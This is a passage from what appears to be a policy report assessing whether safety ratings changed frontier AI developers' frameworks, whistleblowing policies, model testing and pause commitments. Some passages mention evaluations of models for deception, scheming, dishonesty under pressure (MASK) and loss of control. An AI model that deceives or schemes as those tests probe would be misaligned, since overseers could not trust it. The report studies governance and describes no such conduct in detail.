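| Meta publishes its first framework (2025) | Yes | Yes | Seoul deadline | Weak |
| Meta revises its framework | Yes | Mostly not | New laws | Weak |
| xAI publishes draft and final frameworks (2025) | Yes | Partly | Seoul deadline | Weak |
| G42 publishes its framework (2025) | No | – | Seoul deadline | None |
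| Meta tests its new model more thoroughly (2026) | Yes | Yes | New laws, a more capable model | Weak to moderate |
| Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen biological safeguards (2025) | Yes | No clear match | The models' abilities | None shown |

### Surveys, whistleblowing policies and a late model card

No law requires companies to answer FLI's survey, so there are few explanations other than the index when one starts answering. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published responses from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI for the July 2025 index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered for the December edition. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described all five companies as taking part for the first time, although three had already answered in July.

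In December 2025 FLI also told Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey. Meta did so for the next edition. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and xAI stopped answering.

Of the company actions in these cases, Meta's response most closely matches a recommendation, but it is a small change. Filling in a form takes little effort, and xAI's withdrawal suggests that even this much cooperation can be temporary. The answers give outsiders information they would otherwise lack, though a company can describe its procedures without changing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records, for example, that Google described how it investigates whistleblowers' reports, how long this takes and how it protects their identities.

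Whistleblowing policies set out how staff can report concerns and what protects them from retaliation. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, two months before FLI's first index. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the decision with a public row that July over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which appeared to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI's anonymous hotline for employees dates from April 2024, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy* page.

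OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report risks, had sent OpenAI a critique of the old version. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new text at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category with its own review process and promises to acknowledge a report within two business days.

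However, OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the critique. The new policy also links to California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and had come into force less than two weeks earlier. FLI's index could have added to the pressure, but its December recommendations to OpenAI did not include improving this policy.

The link is stronger for Anthropic. The company said in its answers to FLI's survey that its policy on reporting misconduct was not public but that it expected to share more "in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). FLI gave it credit for that promise on 2 December 2025. Later that month, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy but left its policies on other kinds of misconduct unpublished.

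AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That probably understates the role of regulation. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in September, was about to take effect. Anthropic had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of good practice, as the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes.

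AIWI had been campaigning since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, with more than 35 signatories. Its campaign and FLI's index are hard to separate. *Call on AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the index as evidence that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy, and AIWI supported FLI's research on whistleblowing for the July 2026 index. A rating can therefore matter by giving campaigners evidence, even if the company never mentions its grade.

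That pressure did not work on every company. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. By July 2026, only two of the nine companies that FLI graded, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a policy.

The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence that the ratings influenced developers. Google released the model in March 2025 and published the card some weeks later, after journalists had criticised its absence. Neither SaferAI nor FLI released grades in between. Google had also promised in Seoul to be open about its safety practices, so it had reasons other than a grade to publish the card.

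Google has since published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed against the company's safety framework. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives a short summary and refers readers to that report for details. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still placed Google DeepMind slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI for the detail in its model cards.

### New and revised frameworks

Meta promised its first framework in Seoul, before SaferAI or FLI had graded the company, and published it in the month of the deadline. By then both raters had given Meta low grades, and the framework did fill an obvious gap.

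Meta later revised the framework, adding provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies risks, although risk modelling was already its main strength. In December 2025, FLI had instead asked for empowered oversight bodies and clearer authority over decisions to develop and deploy models. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers found that the board still had no specified power over deployment and that Meta had not disclosed some thresholds. Approaching legal deadlines explain the revision better than the ratings do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth because rivals' scores fell, so the rise is weak evidence that the ratings influenced Meta.

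xAI's frameworks show how a company can fill a gap on paper and then weaken what it wrote. By March 2025, five months after SaferAI gave xAI a zero, METR listed a draft framework from the company. That fits SaferAI's criticism, but the Seoul deadline had fallen in February, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too.

xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues, who cite AI Lab Watch. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI hasn't publicly connected the removal to Grok 4, so its reason is unclear.

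xAI dropped thresholds that had been in the draft of its framework, but FLI's December 2025 index didn't mention this and praised xAI for formalising the framework "with quantitative thresholds". FLI may have meant other figures, since the final version does quantify the harm xAI wants to prevent. In July 2026 FLI's reviewers called the remaining thresholds effectively non-binding, because xAI had no procedure connecting them to decisions about deployment.

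xAI eventually published the missing model card for Grok 4. The card FLI later used as evidence is dated 20 August 2025, over a month after the model's release. Both raters had published new grades in July, so the timing would fit a response to them. But xAI also released its final framework that August, and the card may have been part of that work. A late card is also less useful than one published with the model, because people have already been using the model without knowing the results.

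G42 had no obvious low grade to respond to. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported the company's framework on 6 February, days before the Seoul deadline. In its announcement, G42 credited SaferAI and METR with helping to shape the framework's governance and its strategies for limiting risk. G42 also promised internal audits, annual outside reviews and a public transparency report.

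This is the clearest acknowledged example of a rater influencing a framework, but the influence came through advice rather than a grade. SaferAI ranked the framework third only later, so the ranking can't have affected its content. G42's experience suggests that direct help may influence a framework more than a score does when a company has already decided to write one.

### Testing and safeguards

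FLI told Meta in December 2025 to make its risk assessments broader, deeper and more rigorous, and to explain its methods. The model card for Llama 4, Meta's flagship model at the time, mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons, but gave no results against a threshold and few details of how Meta had run them. It didn't cover automated AI research or deceptive behaviour.

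For Muse Spark, its next flagship, Meta published a report with more than fifty pages on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta gave the model tools and repeated attempts at difficult tasks, and tested a version with its refusals removed. Among the outside testers, Apollo Research looked for signs of deception and Irregular tested the model's hacking abilities. According to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected, the outside tests finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely.

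These changes closely match FLI's request and came after it. Some of the improvement may reflect fuller disclosure rather than new testing, since Meta could have tested Llama 4 in ways it never described. But Meta is unlikely to have run all of these tests before without reporting them.

There are several other explanations. SB 53 had begun to require large developers to summarise their risk assessments, and outsiders' role in them, when they released a new frontier model. Muse Spark is also more capable than Llama 4, so Meta had more to test. FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. Meta hasn't said which of these mattered. Its grade for Risk Assessment rose only from a D to a D+.

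The most important new safeguards of 2025 are even less connected to the ratings. In May, Anthropic switched on its protections for "ASL-3", the third safety level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They include classifiers that block dangerous material on biology and chemistry. In *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, an article on AINews, Anthropic credits the policy, which is older than any of the ratings, with speeding up the development of these protections.

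OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute's evidence for December 2025 also includes Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three companies based their decisions on what they concluded about their models.

Anthropic was among the first developers to act, although SaferAI and FLI had both graded it highest. If low grades had been the cause, the developers with the worst grades should have acted first. Outside scrutiny may have made it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to ignore their own thresholds, but neither has said so.

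A rating could lead to safeguards more indirectly, by getting a company to adopt a binding threshold that a model crosses years later. Meta's newer safeguards suggest how this might happen. Without mitigations, Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta released the model after adding mitigations that it judged had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta had no framework when SaferAI and FLI first graded it, so whatever led it to write one may also have led to these safeguards. However, the Seoul promise is more likely than either rating to have prompted the framework.

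### Did companies follow FLI's recommendations?

FLI grades each company and gives it a list of recommended improvements, so the recommendations from December 2025 can be compared with those from July 2026. FLI finished collecting evidence for the two editions just under seven months apart. The December lists contain 31 recommendations, counting two overlapping requests to DeepSeek for a whistleblowing policy as one.

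In the table, "repeated" means FLI made much the same request again. "Unmet" means FLI dropped the request even though its evidence shows no progress, and "unclear" means the evidence is too limited or mixed to tell whether the developer met the request.

| Company | Total | Met | Partly met | Repeated | Unmet | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
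| Google DeepMind | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 31 recommendations, companies met or partly met seven, and FLI repeated about half. The recommendations are broad, so classifying them takes judgement. Only the request for Meta to improve its risk assessments counts as fully met, and a stricter reader would call it partly met because Meta published no tests for manipulation.

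Three of the seven successes concern testing at Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and scheming, although they found no independent audit. Google DeepMind added harder and more realistic cybersecurity tests, but it still pays its outside evaluators, a practice FLI had criticised. Two more successes are the apparent improvements by Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety benchmarks. The last two are Meta's greater openness and its more serious attitude to extreme risks.

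None of the seven is a new safeguard against catastrophic misuse. FLI asked for few specific safeguards of that kind in its lists, so the lists could hardly have led to many. The closest it came was asking OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm to users. FLI didn't repeat either request, but its reviewers still cited lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, so it is unclear what changed.

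In both December and July, FLI recommended that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud write a whistleblowing policy and publish a safety framework. Seven months is long enough to write such a policy, though it is a short time to rebuild a testing programme. FLI had also asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state AI safety laws, and in July it again told both to align their policy positions with their stated commitments.

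The comparison has no control group. Some of the seven improvements would probably have happened without FLI's advice, and nobody knows how many. A better test would be whether companies fix the gaps FLI names more often than similar gaps it leaves out.

Companies can also reverse an improvement after FLI has praised it. In December 2025, FLI commended Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship and for completing outside tests before its staff used a model widely. In its survey answer for the next edition, which covered GLM-5, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

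At least one of FLI's progress notes conflicts with its own evidence. In July 2026, FLI credited Meta with rewarding outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. But according to FLI's evidence sheet, Meta's programme covers only privacy and security problems and has not been updated since Muse Spark's release.

### The gaps that remained

In both December 2025 and July 2026, FLI found no human uplift trial of any company's flagship model. These trials are controlled tests of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

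The finding depends partly on which model FLI counts as the flagship. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. It ran none for Opus 4.7, the model FLI assessed. Panoplia Laboratories tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work, but Google had released newer models before the July index. FLI found no mention of a randomised trial for OpenAI since the GPT-5 model card.

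Companies can run these trials, but they don't run one for every major release. Anthropic ran trials for Opus 4.6 after FLI listed the lack of a trial as a step backwards in December, but it skipped them for the next version. That makes it less likely that the Opus 4.6 trials were a response to FLI.

FLI found plenty of outside testing of models at the leading companies, but no independent audits of safety evaluations at any of the nine. Such an audit checks whether a company's own tests were sound and whether it interpreted the results fairly. FLI's reviewers welcomed Anthropic's promise of outside reviews of its risk reports.

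The outside testers also have limited freedom. OpenAI told FLI that evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say over what its model cards include. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, but payment never depends on the results. METR and the British and American government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators and decides what its model cards include.

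Developers made the least progress on measurable thresholds. In December, FLI asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI for them. In July, it repeated the request to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also asked Meta, and told xAI to make its thresholds binding.

Companies use numbers when they test models. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, the company checked whether its models' abilities were improving at twice the earlier rate. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement of whether the model could replace senior researchers, based on daily use and conversations with staff. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold, but it applied the stronger protections anyway. This was cautious, but an outsider could not have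 predicted the decision from a number in the framework.

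## Have the frameworks converged on a common minimum?

The frameworks have converged only in part. Most have the same main headings, and those of the leading American developers now cover much the same risks. The commitments under those headings still vary a great deal, and four of the nine companies that FLI graded in July 2026 have published no framework.

### The same headings

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine elements. All twelve frameworks cover accountability, future updates and deployment safeguards, and eleven cover security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the company will test its models, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities in tests.

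The table shows the number of elements under which METR lists each company, alongside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Elements covered (of 9) | Missing elements | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | – | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | – | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | – | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | – | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | – | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | – | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full abilities | 11% |
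| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full abilities, test timing | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full abilities | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full abilities, test timing | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment and development, full abilities, test timing | 8% |

Half the frameworks cover everything on the list, so the larger developers do share an outline. But the frameworks have less in common now that more companies have them. When METR first compared them in August 2024, all three policies it studied had capability thresholds and promised to secure model weights. By December 2025, three of the twelve had no capability thresholds.

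METR's edition of 9 December 2025 appears to be the latest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all issued new versions of their frameworks since then, so the table describes the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

A framework can also cover an element while promising very little about it. METR counts OpenAI and Meta among the nine companies that address the timing of tests, yet SaferAI gave both 0% for how often they promise to test.

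### The same risks

Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover chemical or biological weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. Only six cover the automation of AI research, three name loss of control or misalignment, and two cover manipulation.

Several companies set roughly the same threshold for biological weapons risk. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, it is a model that gives substantial help to someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42's threshold is similar, but refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. This is probably the closest thing to a common standard in the frameworks, though terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave each company a lot of room to decide when a model has reached it.

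The companies also differ on what baseline, if any, they measure that help against. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same help. Anthropic's and Microsoft's definitions don't include a baseline.

The frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Meta stops development only when a model could "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios. If a model would significantly help with such a scenario but not uniquely enable it, Meta can't release the model but can continue working on it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold. In biology,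 a model reaches that threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person.

### Different strengths of commitment

SaferAI gives the six frameworks that cover all of METR's elements scores between 18% and 34%, so the best scores almost twice as high as the worst although they cover the same elements. The twelve companies' governance scores vary even more, from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, although all twelve address accountability.

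SaferAI's peer ceiling, the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision on each criterion, helps explain the spread. The ceiling is above the median company's score by 55 percentage points in governance, 33 in risk treatment, 31 in risk identification and 11 in risk analysis.

The gap in risk analysis is small because companies have converged on a poor standard. A company that copied every rival's best provision would still score only 28% by the published figures, or about 39% once they are corrected. The methods needed to do better may not exist yet.

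The large gap in governance means that some developers have already adopted strong provisions that the rest have not. Companies could raise the common minimum in governance within months if they wanted to, so their failure to do so is harder to excuse than their weak risk analysis.

Anthropic's 2026 policy could help spread good provisions. According to GovAI, it commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. GovAI thinks this commitment supports a race to the top and wants other companies to copy it. However, it will have little effect on security, because companies say so little about how they protect their models that Anthropic would rarely have strong evidence that a rival protects its models better.

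Some provisions are missing from almost every framework. Nearly all the frameworks are weak on unknown risks, risk tolerance and protection against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues also found that seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and that only Anthropic has a role similar to an executive risk officer.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that companies rarely explain why they chose their thresholds, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. They also say little about whether the people responsible for managing risk will have the staff and money to do it. SaferAI's Campos co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check, but the standards come from outside the AI industry.

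The search for unknown risks had improved only slightly by mid-2026. Meta now runs exercises to work out whether new abilities could create new dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other kinds of risk exist. Neither of Anthropic's two current documents describes a way of looking for new kinds of risk before release.

### What made the frameworks alike?

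Much of the similarity comes from copying. GovAI reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on METR's original proposal.

The framework xAI published in June 2026 (xAI, 2026) shares two consecutive sentences with one OpenAI had published a month earlier to meet its legal obligations. The sentences describe how the company judges the risk that remains after safeguards. In one of them, xAI promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its framework, unlike OpenAI's, does not define such tiers. xAI's definition of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also matches Google DeepMind's almost word for word.

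xAI may not have taken these passages directly from its rivals. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers public-domain text for developers to reuse, drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, and companies that start from the same template will end up with similar documents. Whatever the source, a shared sentence is poor evidence of a shared standard if one of the companies has left out the part that gives it meaning.

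Advisers and industry bodies probably helped as well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has published a series of technical reports on frameworks. All six members' frameworks cover at least eight of METR's nine elements. Among the other six companies, only G42's framework does, and G42 had help from METR and SaferAI. This is consistent with advice spreading a common outline, but the Forum's members are also large companies with the staff to write a thorough document.

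The Seoul commitments explain why so many companies wrote frameworks, since nine of the twelve appeared after the summit, though they explain less about what the frameworks contain. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, but METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere, all of which had signed.

Ratings are a weak explanation for the convergence. METR had already found the frameworks' main shared elements in August 2024, before SaferAI or FLI had graded any developer. If the raters had shaped the common outline, it would presumably include what they ask for most insistently, such as a stated risk tolerance, but nearly every framework lacks these elements.

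The law has had a clearer effect, at least on which risks companies cover. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The table shows how many of these each company covered in the documents METR compared, and how many it covered by July 2026. Misalignment counts as loss of control, and a company that covers only biological and chemical weapons still counts as covering the weapons category.

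| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | No | 2 | 3 |

The four signatories now cover all four risks, while Meta, which refused to sign, still leaves out manipulation. California's law can't explain this, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, and Anthropic added manipulation only in a later version of the document it first wrote for California. Five companies are a small sample, but whether a company signed explains the pattern better than anything else does.

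The frameworks have also influenced regulation. GovAI describes the early frameworks as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state proposals modelled on industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. California followed this pattern. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and convened experts to work out a new approach before the legislature took up SB 53.

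The resulting law, SB 53, mostly specifies which topics a framework must cover. It requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the company still decides where to set them. The European Code is stricter because it requires measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Do the legal documents promise less?

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one for regulators. The frameworks for regulators cover more risks and smaller disasters, but they commit the companies to less in several other respects.

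Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first plan of its kind from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and now manipulation, none of which has a threshold in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. Any incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage also counts as catastrophic under the framework.

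The voluntary policy goes further in other ways. Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that automates research only in this policy, where it also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the voluntary policy as Anthropic's view of best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

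OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is more explicitly a minimum. OpenAI wrote it to meet "baseline legal requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's legal document and its Preparedness Framework use identical wording for their biological thresholds. The legal document uses the same figures for deaths and damage as Anthropic's, whereas the Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it affects thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But the legal document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, while the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against Critical risks during development. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and gives none for manipulation.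 The legal document serves as a public summary for European purposes, so the version regulators see may contain more.

xAI's documents show most clearly how a framework can cover more and commit to less. In the version it wrote for California in December 2025, xAI (2025) named the tests it used and set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit was very lax, but MASK is public, so an outsider could have checked it. The restricted questions came from an internal benchmark, so outsiders had to take that result on trust.

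The June 2026 version follows the structure of the European Code and adds manipulation to the risks it covers, but it contains no named tests or numerical limits. xAI now promises to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year and to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also now plans for government-backed thieves, whereas it previously promised only to stop thieves without such backing. Without a published limit, outsiders can no longer check even whether a model is honest enough to meet xAI's standard for release.

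FLI's latest grades largely do not reflect these changes. Its evidence sheet covers both of Anthropic's documents, but for OpenAI it covers only the Preparedness Framework. For xAI it uses the August 2025 version, although xAI had published its Californian framework in December. The June version came out after FLI stopped collecting evidence.

Having two documents also affects which promises the state can enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for violating its own framework, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that the legal document is the one that counts for this purpose. The state therefore probably cannot fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary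 policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, although Anthropic made the change openly.

Enforcing the promises in the legal documents will be difficult too. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measures the law against ten principles and finds at best partial alignment, mainly because the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but not to show that they can do it.

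Most of the law's requirements also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, only a few models exceeded this compute threshold as of October 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently could stay below it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, which is another reason the voluntary documents still matter.

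### The companies without a framework

The nine companies in FLI's 2026 index share no common minimum, because any minimum has to begin with a published framework and four of them (Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) don't have one. Those four are French or Chinese, while the five that have published a framework all belong to American groups.

Signing a pledge made little difference. Mistral and Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have also signed a set of safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a Chinese ministry. The commitments include testing models and assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", but one of FLI's reviewers dismissed such pledges as generic.

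The Chinese companies work within a different system, and a missing document doesn't prove that they ignore catastrophic risks. China has a voluntary national standard for AI risk management that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to develop weapons. But FLI found no binding national rule requiring the three companies to have a safety framework, and the stricter local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen don't apply to them.

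Mistral has less excuse for not publishing a framework, because it signed the EU's Code as well as the Seoul commitments. It may have written one without publishing it, since the Code requires signatories with the most capable models to give a framework to the AI Office. That could satisfy a regulator, but raters can't grade an unpublished framework and rivals can't match it. Mistral still hadn't published one by June 2026, despite its promise in Seoul and its last place in FLI's index.

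## Why did developers weaken pause commitments while they were being graded?

A promise to pause is easy for a developer to keep while its models are far from a dangerous threshold, but much harder once they get close. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added conditions that let them relax a safeguard if their rivals don't apply a similar one. FLI's reviewers criticised these changes, but the companies' grades mostly rose or held steady, so the ratings gave developers little reason to keep their promises.

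### The old and new wording

| Company | Earlier position | Later position | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety work falls behind | February 2026: promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Removed as a general promise |
| OpenAI | 2023: no competitor condition | April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Made subject to a competitor condition |
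| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no competitor condition | February 2025: adopting its protocols may depend on whether others do; narrower wording from September 2025 | Softened, and in effect void according to FLI's reviewers |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Revised since | Relative to rivals from the start, and weaker since according to FLI's reviewers |

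Anthropic's first policy said its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

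In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that this clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made all its commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

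Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker promises and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to keep going.

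Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. But its old policy would have required protection against theft by hostile states for more dangerous models, and that requirement became a recommendation to the whole industry. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and described this as a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Under the current version, Anthropic is to "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy doesn't require it, which is encouraging but isn't a commitment it could break.

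OpenAI's condition has more safeguards. Before lowering its protections, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

The competitor condition still undoes part of a strength in OpenAI's framework. The framework measures biological risk against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a rival's newer model can't make OpenAI's look harmless. But the condition applies to safeguards, so OpenAI could accept that its model is dangerous and use weaker ones anyway because a rival did.

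Google DeepMind removed its broadest condition in September 2025. It can still lower its recommended security if a model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also says its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

Meta built a comparison with other models into its threshold for stopping development. A model reaches the threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model would enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold, however dangerous it is. Williams and colleagues found similar reasoning at Microsoft and Amazon, which compare a model's help with that of other available tools, and those tools may include rivals' models.

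### The companies' reasons

Anthropic has given the longest explanation. When it released version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) assessed what the policy had achieved since 2023. On the race to the top, it wrote that the policy had encouraged other companies to adopt "somewhat similar standards". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks within a few months, some companies had built filters like Anthropic's against biological misuse, and governments had begun to require frameworks.

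This is fair evidence that other companies imitated Anthropic early on, although Google DeepMind took eight months, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. It is weaker evidence of a race to the top, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since added conditions that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's assessment left those conditions out, and it didn't credit ratings with any of the progress.

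Anthropic then described what had gone wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, for example, considers its highest security level "currently not possible".

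According to the policy, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

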